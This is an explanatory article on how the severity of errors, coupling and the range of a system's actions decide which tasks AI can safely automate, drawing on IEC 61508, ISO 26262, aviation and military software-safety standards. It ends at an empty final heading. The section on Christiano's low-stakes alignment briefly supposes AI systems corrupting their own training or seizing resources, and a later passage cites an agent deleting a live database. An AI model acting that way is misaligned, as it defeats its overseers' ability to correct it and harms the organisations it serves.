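# How the stakes of error and the range of actions decide what AI may safely automate

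## What makes a task error-critical, and what is an action set?

Organisations use AI systems to filter email, read medical scans, approve card payments, steer vehicles and edit the software that runs their businesses. All of these systems make mistakes. Whether a system can safely be given a task depends largely on how much harm a mistake can do and what the system can do before someone or something stops it. Safety engineers have graded machine functions on versions of these two variables for decades. AI laws, official guidance and frameworks for AI agents (AI systems that choose and carry out steps toward a goal by using software tools) now use similar criteria.

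A task is *error-critical* if one or a few errors can cause serious harm that is hard to repair. Setting the dose on a hospital drug pump is error-critical, unlike suggesting the next song. A system's *action set* is all the outputs and operations through which it can change something outside itself. Error-criticality depends on the task rather than the system, so two systems can do the same task with very different action sets. One program for chest X-rays might only reorder a radiologist's queue, while another might send patients home.

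### From fault to harm

Engineers distinguish between errors, failures and hazards, which are much the same thing in everyday speech, because they can often stop one from turning into the next. Much of the vocabulary for computing comes from a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* defines a *failure* as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error.

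Suppose a technician enters a drug into a hospital pump's library with the decimal point one place too far to the right. The wrong entry is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months until a nurse selects that drug. The pump's memory then holds a rate of 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5, which is an error. If the pump has a hard limit of 20, the software rejects the value and the pump never delivers it. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the outside of the system. Without the limit, the pump starts to deliver 50, which is a failure.

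The International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) entry for *hazard* (2013) defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. A pump infusing a drug into a patient's arm ten times too fast is a hazard even before the patient is hurt. For a whole system, it is more useful to think of a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances. In the pump example, the circumstances are the drug, the patient's weight and whether a nurse looks in during the next ten minutes. *Harm* is the injury itself. *Risk*, in the IEC's entry for *risk* (2013), combines the probability of harm with its severity.

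The chain can also start again one level up, in the ward, where the pump's failure is a fault in the patient's care. Laprie therefore draws the chain as a repeating sequence in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*.

Accidents can also happen when every component works as designed but the components interact unsafely, as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Avižienis and colleagues partly allow for this, since they also count it as a failure when a system meets an inadequate specification. People who work on machine learning use "error" for any wrong output, which Avižienis and colleagues would call a failure. The word has this looser sense in "error-critical".

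### What makes an error expensive

Severity is how bad the harm is if it occurs, regardless of how likely it is. It differs from exposure, the number of people within reach, as industrial accidents show. The sociologist Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, puts the deaths from the gas leak at Bhopal in India at between 4,000 and 10,000. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a disaster on Bhopal's scale, because the other conditions (the wrong wind, a crowded neighbourhood, no warning) did not all coincide. The Flixborough chemical plant in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were on site and most of the townspeople were away shopping. An operator can therefore go decades without a disaster even though a single error could still cause one.

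How critical an error is also depends on how likely someone is to notice it. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. By contrast, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, single out software engineering as a field where a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. Checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. Long-range planning has no right answer to check against, and an early mistake compounds through every later step.

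Noticing an error helps only if there is still time to act. At Three Mile Island there was barely enough time. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core. He also compares two dam failures. The Vaiont dam in Italy failed without warning and 3,000 people died, while the Grand Teton dam in the United States gave a few hours' warning and only a few people died.

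Reversibility is a separate matter from time, since it concerns what anyone can do after the effect has occurred. It also has degrees. A company that keeps backups can restore a deleted file by itself. A payment to the wrong account may come back, but only if the recipient or the recipient's bank cooperates, and perhaps not in full. (Some frameworks for AI agents sort actions into classes on this basis.)

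Finally, it matters whether errors occur independently or together. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If the errors are independent, its owner can expect about 10 a day, and the chance of more than 30 in a day is below one in a million. Now suppose the errors share a cause, so that each day's decisions are either all right or all wrong. The long-run average is still 10 errors a day, but the owner sees none on 999 days out of 1,000 and 10,000 on the remaining day. Both systems have the same error rate, but only the first is safe to run on the assumption that staff will correct the errors afterwards.

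*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), describes how a bank's agents could all come to share a flaw. Several large US institutions now let their staff build agents on a shared platform. A compromised entry in that platform's tool catalogue, or a template that grants overly broad access, would appear in every agent at once.

A shared cause of failure does not always lead to catastrophe. The Year 2000 date problem affected computers everywhere at the same moment, but Perrow notes that the resulting failures, in cash machines, power plants, traffic lights and elsewhere, stayed isolated. He attributes this to extensive repairs beforehand and to a world less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

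### Tight coupling

Coupling is one of two variables in Perrow's theory of accidents, which he published in 1984 after studying Three Mile Island. In a tightly coupled process, the steps cannot be delayed, they run in one fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. In a loosely coupled process, people can delay, reorder or improvise. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary, defines tight coupling by time. Once the process starts, it must finish within a certain period. Tight coupling therefore leaves no time to recover, and a problem that staff could easily contain in a loosely coupled process escalates before they have understood it.

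Perrow's other variable is complexity, the tendency of parts to interact in ways nobody foresaw. It is independent of coupling. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, so when a part fails, everyone understands what has happened but may be unable to do anything about it. A university is complex, but its loose coupling lets it delay or reverse a dean's mistaken decision.

Perrow concluded that some accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, and that society should abandon, shrink or redesign those systems that could kill hundreds of people in a single accident. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy (spare parts and backup systems), which adds complexity, and that he overlooks remedies that need not, such as switching to non-hazardous materials, simplifying the design and decoupling its parts. A rival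 school of researchers had cited air traffic control as a complex, tightly coupled system with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is safe because its design is deliberately decoupled. Controllers work in separate sectors with carefully limited handovers, and they keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake before it affects safety.

Dulac and colleagues disagree with Perrow less than it seems. Perrow's encyclopedia entry also gives air traffic control as a case of successful decoupling, and it recommends decoupling as policy. But Perrow sees no clear way out for the riskiest plants short of massive redesign and lost efficiency, whereas Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. On either view, designers can change coupling, so a task can be error-critical in one setting and much less so in another, such as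 one where the bank holds payments until the next morning.

### Tolerance for error and low stakes

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) reached a similar criterion in *What can machine learning do?*, which considers which jobs machine learning could take over. They listed eight conditions that make a task suitable, and one is a tolerance for error. They reason that learning algorithms reach their answers statistically, so training rarely brings them to 100% accuracy. A task that needs provably correct answers is therefore a poor fit, even if the average result is good.

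Some of the other conditions now apply less well. One ruled out tasks that need long chains of reasoning, but Reid and colleagues describe rapid gains since late 2024 in agents that plan and carry out many steps. The condition about errors has lasted better because it concerns the task and not the state of the technology, and it will apply for as long as systems make errors. But it is rather vague, because "tolerance" could mean that each error does little harm, or that errors are serious but rare enough to accept. These call for quite different precautions.

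The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) gives a sharper version in *Low-stakes alignment*, which calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Christiano wanted to isolate a manageable piece of the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), in which researchers could look for a good training objective without also having to rule out rare disasters. The definition also works as a deployment criterion, though he did not propose it as one. Unlike tolerance for error alone, it implies that people can correct a system's errors by retraining it before the errors accumulate into anything irreversible.

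The formal statement has two important quantities. Let $\rho$ be a bound on how much difference any single output can make to the total value achieved, assuming the system behaves well from then on. Let $k$ be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developers can put into service a model trained on the latest data. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is to come within

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

of the value that a system with the right aims would have achieved. The product $\rho k$ is the damage the system can do before retraining catches up with it. Since the gap grows only with the square root of $T$, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system runs for longer.

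Suppose a web shop uses a model to translate product descriptions, a bad translation costs at most 5 euros in lost sales, and the shop retrains the model every 10,000 translations. Then the most it can lose between retrainings, $\rho k$, is 50,000 euros, which a large retailer can absorb while the model improves. For a system that opens the gates of a dam, $\rho$ might be the cost of a flooded valley. Even retraining after every decision, which gives the smallest possible $k$ of 1, would leave a potential loss of $\rho$, which is too high.

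Another of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's conditions contains part of this idea. They say the thing being learned should not change too fast relative to the supply of new training data. They cite spam filters as a success because new email arrives faster than spammers change their methods. Christiano also compares the speed of change with the speed of learning, but he considers the harm from errors made in the meantime.

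Christiano splits the total loss into one term per decision, the value of a good output minus the value of the actual one. Known results on learning from a stream of cases show that such a sum can be kept to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ when the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point). The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, and for those he offers a heuristic argument and says that he cannot easily prove the bound.

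The argument also assumes that someone can tell good outputs from bad ones. He concedes that nobody can compute the true value of each output, partly because feedback on some decisions arrives only years later. The argument further assumes that the systems can't corrupt their own training or seize resources quickly, since people could then no longer correct them.

Even when all of this holds, a long series of small decisions can go badly. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great damage in that world if people did not understand the steps. Retraining corrects only the errors that somebody recognises, so the chance of detection matters just as much when each error does little harm by itself.

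### The action set

Christiano's formula takes $\rho$ as given, but in practice it depends on what people connect the system to. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) wrote in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that the harm AI could do at the time was limited to the power that people put directly under its control. Their clearest example is weapons. An autonomous weapon can be more dangerous than other machines even if it fails in the same ways, because the same malfunction does far more damage.

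The limit they describe is less reassuring than it sounds. Hsu and colleagues observe that even the teams that deploy agents do not always fully measure what those agents can do. A system's *effective action set*, meaning everything it can actually do in its environment, may be larger than what its designers declared.

It helps to separate three properties of a system that people often treat as a single scale of "power" or "autonomy": the *size* of the action set (how many different things the system can do), the *magnitude* of each action (how much a single one can change) and *autonomy* (how far the system acts without a person deciding or approving each step). For agents built on language models, Reid and colleagues distinguish the harness, the program that runs the agent's cycle of planning, acting and observing, from the scaffold, which gives the model access to tools. Approval checkpoints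 in the harness set the agent's autonomy, and tools in the scaffold extend its actions, so a developer can change either without changing the other.

Some examples, most of them invented, show how far the three can vary separately:

| System | Size of action set | Largest single action | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that reads server logs overnight and writes a summary | Very small | A misleading summary | High |
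| Assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval | Very small | Emptying the account | Low |
| Card-fraud system that approves or declines payments | Two outputs | One wrong decision on one payment | High |
| Coding agent in a disposable test environment | Enormous | Loss of a copy | High |
| Launch control that outputs "fire" or "hold" | Two outputs | Many deaths | Low or high |

The transfer assistant can do more harm than the log reader, even though a person approves its transfers and nobody approves the log reader's steps. One wrong account number and one inattentive click can move money that may never come back. The worst the log reader can do is mislead the engineer who reads its summary in the morning, and that engineer still has the logs. This holds only if the log reader is truly read-only. If it can also send email, it can leak whatever it reads.

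Hsu and colleagues describe an agent's autonomy and its permitted actions separately, and treat a product with read-only access in a test environment as a different risk from the same product with access to live systems. But their scale of autonomy does not fully separate the two, because its lowest tier covers any system that cannot act. The log reader would be placed there even though it works all night unsupervised.

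Their example, the card-fraud system, sits at the top of their scale because it decides within milliseconds and with no person involved. This is tolerable partly because the system can act only within pre-set rules, and partly because a wrong decision usually results in one lost payment or an annoyed customer. The launch control has an action set of the same size, but one of its two outputs is irreversible and kills people. The small action set does not make that output safer.

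The size of an action set matters for a different reason, which is that larger sets make errors harder to anticipate. If a system has only two outputs, an engineer can think through what happens if it produces either one at the wrong moment. Nobody can do that for an agent that can type any command into a computer, so the coding agent in the table is acceptable only because everything it can reach is a copy.

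## How do safety engineers grade the harm a failure could cause?

Several industries have agreed on schemes for deciding how reliable a function must be. Three of the most widely used cover industrial safety equipment (IEC 61508), road vehicles (ISO 26262) and civil aircraft. In all three, engineers start from the harm a failure would cause, then determine how rarely the function may fail and how carefully its makers must build it. The function's own failure probability is therefore a requirement that results from the analysis rather than an input to it.

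### Industrial equipment

IEC 61508 applies to electrical and electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as a controller that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the pressure climbs too high. It has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The standard gives a final SIL only to a whole safety function, according to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a notice from the British standards body BSI inviting comments on a draft of the next edition.

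Engineers can choose the level with a *risk graph*, a decision tree with four parameters. Consequence runs from a minor injury to many deaths. Exposure is the share of time people spend in the danger zone, and avoidance is whether they could escape once things start to go wrong. The demand rate is how often the dangerous situation would arise without a safety system. Engineers often put numbers on the graph by treating each step in a parameter as a factor of ten.

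Suppose the pressure in a boiler climbs dangerously once every five years, which is a demand rate $d$ of 0.2 a year. An explosion would kill one person if anyone were nearby, someone is nearby 10% of the time, and there would be no time to run. The owner is prepared to accept one death from this cause in 100,000 years. Since only one explosion in ten would kill anybody, the owner can accept an explosion rate $h$ of one in 10,000 years. The cut-off's probability of failure on demand (PFD) must then satisfy

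$$\text{PFD} \le \frac{h}{d} = \frac{0.0001}{0.2} = 0.0005,$$

or one failure in 2,000 demands. That falls in the band for SIL 3:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
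| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the same bands for failure on demand. These bands apply to functions that rarely have to act, and *Control systems*, from the British safety regulator HSE, sets the limit at once a year. The hourly rates apply to functions that act more often or continuously, such as a turbine's speed control, where a failure may lead directly to an unsafe state.

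The grade depends on each parameter. If a worker stood next to the boiler all day, every explosion would kill someone, the limit would fall to one failure in 20,000 demands, and the cut-off would need SIL 4. If instead an alarm gave people a 90% chance of getting out, SIL 2 would be enough.

The result depends just as heavily on the owner's limit of one death in 100,000 years. A limit of one death in 10,000 years would also bring the cut-off down to SIL 2. *Common Misunderstandings About the Practical Application of IEC 61508* (Pearce, Catmur and Stevens, 2004) reports from refineries and petrochemical plants that people who apply the standard do not always understand how much such risk criteria matter. The graph printed in the standard is only a generalised example. The equipment maker Omron warns in *What Factors Should I Take Into Account* that using the graph's figures unchanged will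 not necessarily make a particular plant safe enough.

The graph is also coarse. *An improved risk graph approach for determination of safety integrity levels (SILs)* lists five factors that an engineer has to weigh in setting the avoidance parameter, including whether skilled people supervise the process, how fast the danger develops, how easily people recognise it and whether there is an escape route. The graph therefore records much of what makes an error serious as one of only two values, "possible" or "almost impossible".

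### Cars

ISO 26262 has four *automotive safety integrity levels* (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. A function that falls below A needs only the manufacturer's ordinary quality management (QM). *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, applies the whole procedure to a typical car's brakes.

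They graded each hazard on three factors. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal or life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure, graded from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a driving situation where the failure would be dangerous. Becker and colleagues give E4 to situations that can take up more than 10% of driving time. Controllability, graded from C0 to C3, is how well the people involved, including passengers and bystanders, can avoid the harm by reacting in time.

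The standard then has a table covering the 36 combinations of the three factors, excluding the zero classes. The level depends on the sum of the three class numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Lowering any factor by one class therefore lowers the result by one level until it reaches QM. Only one combination gives D, and half of them give QM.

Take a car that brakes when nobody wants it to. Becker and colleagues grade unintended deceleration D, which is possible only with S3, E4 and C3. The first row below is a situation that would fit that grade, and the others are invented variations on it:

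| Unintended braking | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking in fast, heavy traffic | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| The same, but drivers can normally avoid a crash | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Full braking that can happen only in a rare manoeuvre | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |
| A sudden stop in slow traffic, with light injuries | S1 | E4 | C3 | B |
| Gentle braking that drivers behind can easily match | S1 | E4 | C1 | QM |

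The last row suggests that limiting what a system can do is an easy way to lower its grade. If a parking assistant can only brake gently, an error in it does much less harm, however often it happens. Becker and colleagues mention that some manufacturers set a threshold, such as 0.2 g, above which a deceleration counts as unintended. Some schemes grade software directly by how much control it has.

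How dangerous a hazard is depends on the situation, so Becker and colleagues drew up 201 driving situations and gave each hazard the worst grade it received in any of them. They also stress that a low level does not mean mild harm, because a hazard that could kill may still get an A or QM if the situation is rare or drivers can easily cope with it.

The grade also depends on what else in the car still works. Unintended sideways motion caused by a brake fault gets only a B, because the analysts assumed the driver could still steer. The same motion might get a higher grade if a steering fault caused it.

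Controllability is the hardest of the three factors to rate. When Becker and colleagues considered a car that accelerates by itself at high speed in heavy traffic, one analyst rated controllability C2 and another C3. They agreed on severity and exposure in every situation for that hazard, but never agreed on the hazard's overall level, which the report lists as C. Controllability also depends on the driver. If a car drives itself while its passengers sleep, only other road users can react, so faults that a driver would have corrected get a higher level even though the brakes are the same.

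### Aircraft

Civil aviation grades *failure conditions*, meaning the effects of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it. The table draws on FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The last column gives the matching levels in DO-178, the industry's standard for airborne software:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
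|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About $10^{-3}$ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About $10^{-7}$ | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About $10^{-9}$ | A |

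The scheme has no separate factor for controllability. The crew's ability to cope is already part of the definition of each class.

The target of one in a billion comes from accident statistics. According to *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance, the historical risk of a serious accident from operational and airframe-related causes was about one per million flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the rest of the derivation. All of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours, which is a tenth of the historical figure. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could kill, so each gets a hundredth of that allowance:

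$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour.}$$

The FAA describes a failure this rare as one that nobody expects to see in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in total. A single failure condition exactly at the target would occur 0.06 times on average, and a hundred such conditions would cause an average of six accidents. The description therefore fits each failure condition separately, but it fits the aircraft as a whole only if most of the conditions are well below their limits.

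The FAA does not let manufacturers rely on the calculation alone. They must also assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however improbable, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. One reason for the FAA's caution is that such analyses are uncertain. A part with a calculated failure rate of one in 10 billion hours would pass the numerical test, but it still could not normally be the only thing keeping the aircraft in the air. By the same logic, a very low error rate would not qualify a single AI component for that role.

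The three schemes count deaths differently. The highest severity class in ISO 26262 is S3, so a fault that kills one driver is rated the same as one that kills a busload of passengers. The top aviation class starts at two deaths and covers any larger number. Only the IEC 61508 risk graph separates one death from several and several from many. An organisation that uses one of these scales for AI also adopts its upper limit, which matters most where one error can affect very many people.

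### What a level demands

ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, lists three requirements for achieving a SIL. The function must meet its target failure rate. Its hardware must have a suitable architecture, judged by how many faults it can tolerate and what share of its failures are safe. And its makers must have designed and built it by a sufficiently rigorous method. The standard calls this third requirement *systematic capability*.

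The third requirement exists because hardware and software fail in different ways. Pressure switches wear out, and an engineer who watches 10,000 of them can count how many fail each year. Redundancy also helps, because if two switches fail independently, each once in 100 demands, both will fail only once in 10,000 demands.

Software does not wear out. If a programmer has mixed up two units of pressure, the program will give the wrong answer whenever the faulty line runs with the relevant inputs, and only then. A backup computer running the same code will make the same mistake at the same moment. Counting failures in a batch of copies reveals very little about such a fault, because every copy has it.

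The standards therefore grade the care that goes into software. IEC's 2025 draft of the software part of IEC 61508 has a mandatory annex on selecting techniques and measures, and it covers the process from the safety specification to later modifications. The aviation version is called *development assurance*. According to the FAA, an advisory group warned in 1998 that the usual methods of analysis might not be adequate for highly integrated, software-based systems, and the industry added requirements for process and verification.

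Safety engineers require less care when a failure would do less harm. NASA puts aircraft software at the two lowest DO-178 levels in the same class as ordinary engineering tools, and sets fewer and less rigorous requirements for the lower classes.

The weak point of this approach is that nobody has a formula that turns a careful process into a failure rate. Level A software has passed stricter checks than level C software and ought to have fewer faults, but the letter does not mean that it will fail less than once in a billion hours. (Whether testing could ever confirm such a rate is another matter.)

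### Components that learn

Process rigour works to the extent that people can follow the reasoning from a requirement to the code. Somebody writes down what the brakes should do, a programmer implements it, and a reviewer can check each line against its requirement. Reviewers can't check a neural network that recognises pedestrians this way, because its behaviour comes from training on examples, using a method its developers chose. If the network misses a man in a dark coat, there may be no misread requirement or mistyped line to find.

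*ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Embedded Computing Design, attributes the problem to a different assumption in ISO 26262, that safety-critical software always gives the same output for the same input. This is only part of the problem. Once its training has ended, a neural network can meet that assumption and still be just as hard to assure, because it may treat two nearly identical images differently and nobody can identify the rule it followed. Agents built on language models often don't meet the assumption. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that such agents are inherently random, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next.

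ISO/PAS 8800, published in late 2024, is the car industry's specification for AI in road vehicles. It keeps the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and adds requirements for the parts that use machine learning. According to Embedded Computing Design, developers must define the *operational design domain* (the conditions under which the system is meant to work) and show that the vehicle enforces those limits while driving. They must also document the source and quality of the training data and show that the system behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions.

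The last requirement means that the case that software is safe rests partly on measured performance, whereas under ISO 26262 it rests mostly on how people made the software. Measured performance suits a learned component better, but engineers must then decide how many kilometres or images are enough, and a component at the top of the scale would need a great many.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has similarly proposed *learning assurance*, which extends development assurance to the choice of data, the training and the verification of the trained model.

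The next edition of IEC 61508 will be more cautious. The draft scope published by BSI sorts software into three technology classes. Class I is software that existing safety methods can handle. Class II is software for which those methods fall short, but developers can make up the difference with additional methods. Class III is software for which nobody has yet identified a satisfactory set of methods. The draft covers class I algorithms, covers class II algorithms only together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, and does not cover class III. A company can still apply a SIL to the hardware that runs any of the three, so a claim that an AI product "runs on SIL 3 hardware" may be true without giving any information about the model. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition, which does not include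 these classes, remains in force.

Aviation offers an older precedent for functions whose failure probability nobody can work out. The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment from its probability targets, because too many different factors can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. For some brake failures, it limits the effect by requiring that no single failure more than double the distance the aircraft needs to stop. Limiting the effect seems a promising model for learned components, since engineers can often limit what a component can do even when they can't say how often it will be wrong.

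### Can the grades rank risks?

Many organisations use a *risk matrix*, which is simpler than any of these schemes. Its rows are bands of probability, its columns are bands of severity, and each cell has a rating such as "low" or "high". The risk analyst Tony Cox criticised the practice in a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* As summarised by the risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018), Cox's criticisms are that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

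A simple example shows how a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a company's matrix has one band for yearly probabilities from 10% to 50%, and divides losses into "medium" (100,000 to 1 million euros) and "high" (over 1 million). Risk A has a 12% chance of causing a loss of 1.2 million euros, and risk B has a 45% chance of causing a loss of 900,000. Both are in the same probability band, so A gets the higher rating because its loss is larger. But A's expected loss is 144,000 euros a year and B's is 405,000, so a manager who follows the matrix will deal with the smaller risk first.

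Such mistakes become systematic if severe events tend to be rare and mild ones frequent. Suppose a matrix scores probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale into two bands at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is above it. Suppose also that the two values always add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.65 and severity 0.10 is then "medium", with a product of 0.065, while a risk with 0.375 on both scales is "low", with a product of about 0.14. Every "low" risk in this example is larger than every "medium" one, so a manager would rank the risks better by choosing at random. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which works through Cox's proof, draws the same conclusion about negative correlation in general.

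Safety engineers tend to produce this pattern on purpose. The FAA's targets allow an aircraft to have frequent failures only if they are mild, and require severe failures to be extremely rare. Anyone who then ranks the remaining risks with a matrix is using it where Cox expects it to perform worst.

Defenders reply that a matrix was meant to screen hazards, not to measure them. Talbot accepts that matrices have many limitations but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, writing about public health, grant that a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low. This is reasonable when the risks are far apart, since no sensible matrix will rate a paper cut above an equally likely gas explosion.

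Cox accepted even that much only conditionally. In a passage reproduced by Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, he wrote that matrices do not necessarily help people focus on the most serious problems. They can be very useful when probability and severity rise together, but he thought the opposite case, where more probable failures are less severe, might be common in practice. The defence therefore needs evidence about how the risks in question are distributed, which a team that has only filled in a matrix won't have.

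The criticism is less serious for the three engineering schemes. The ASIL table is a kind of matrix with a third axis, and it can put two hazards in the wrong order, but its main purpose is to set a requirement for each hazard separately. If the analysts misjudge unintended acceleration by one class, that function gets one level too much or too little care, and the requirements for the other hazards stay the same. The ranking problem returns if somebody uses the levels to decide which hazard to spend money on.

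The spacing between the steps on a severity scale also matters. Rabanser and colleagues borrow from safety engineering to score AI agents, multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that makes a trivial mistake in 4% of its tasks therefore gets the same safety score as one that makes a disastrous mistake, such as deleting a company's live database, in 1% of them. The FAA's limits, by contrast, require a catastrophic failure to be a million times rarer than a minor one. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters, but the safety score is also an average and can hide them too.

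## How does the grade change with the control given to software?

A car's parking assistant gets a lower grade if it can only brake gently. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, goes further by grading software separately on how much control it has over dangerous equipment. Two programs that could each contribute to a death can therefore need very different amounts of checking.

The Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012) uses a separate scale for software. For an ordinary hazard, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. The standard calls that probability "difficult at best" to determine for a single software function, because most software is written for one application and has no history of failures to count. It therefore replaces probability with the degree of control given to the software.

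### The two scales

Severity has four categories, and a hazard belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria:

| Severity | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
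| 3 Marginal | At least one lost working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury without a lost working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

One death and a thousand deaths both fall in the top category, so the scale has the same upper limit as the one for cars.

The *software control category* has five levels:

| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
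| 1 Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and no planned safeguard can catch an error in time |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition |
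| 4 Influential | Supplies safety-related information to an operator, who does not have to act on it to avoid an accident |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant equipment nor supplies safety-significant information |

Whether software counts as "autonomous" here depends on its *control authority*, the power of its output to cause a hazard before another component or a person can prevent it. A boiler controller may run all night with nobody in the building and still be in category 2, because an independent valve will release the pressure if the controller makes an error. If the pressure could rise faster than the valve can open, the same controller would be in category 1.

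The standard also puts some software that only displays information in Category 2, along with software that runs equipment backed by a safeguard. For example, a screen that tells an operator to shut down a reactor within a minute controls no equipment, but people may die if the screen freezes.

### From the two scales to a list of work

A matrix turns the two categories into a *software criticality index* from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most work:

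| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 5 requires nothing more once safety engineers have confirmed that the software has no bearing on safety. At index 4, the developers must carry out safety-specific testing. At index 3, the testing must be in-depth, and they must also analyse the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives guidance on carrying out these tasks.

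Control makes the most difference when the harm is severe. Across the first four control categories, the index runs from 1 to 3 in the Catastrophic column but stays at 4 in the Negligible column. Fully autonomous software that can cause an injury requiring a few days off work gets index 3, the same as software that only influences a decision in which somebody could die. Software gets index 5 only if it has no safety role, however low the severity.

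The index sets how much evidence the developers need. The Department of Defense states that the matrix is not an assessment of risk. NDIA, a US defence industry association, summarises the procedure in four steps. Engineers start from an identified hazard and its risk, decide how much control the software has over that hazard, look up the index, and then review whether the developers have done the required work. If they have, the engineers use the results to reassess the hazard.

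If the work is unfinished, that itself counts as risk. The software's contribution to risk is then recorded as High at index 1, Serious at index 2, Medium at index 3 and Low at index 4. The programme manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must also agree. This seems sensible, since a manager can't save money by skipping the analysis and then report that nobody found a problem.

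Organisations can adapt the tables with approval. The Department of the Air Force (2026) does so for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, by treating Serious software risk as High. As a result, software at index 2 needs the code analysis that the original standard requires only at index 1.

### One pump, several jobs

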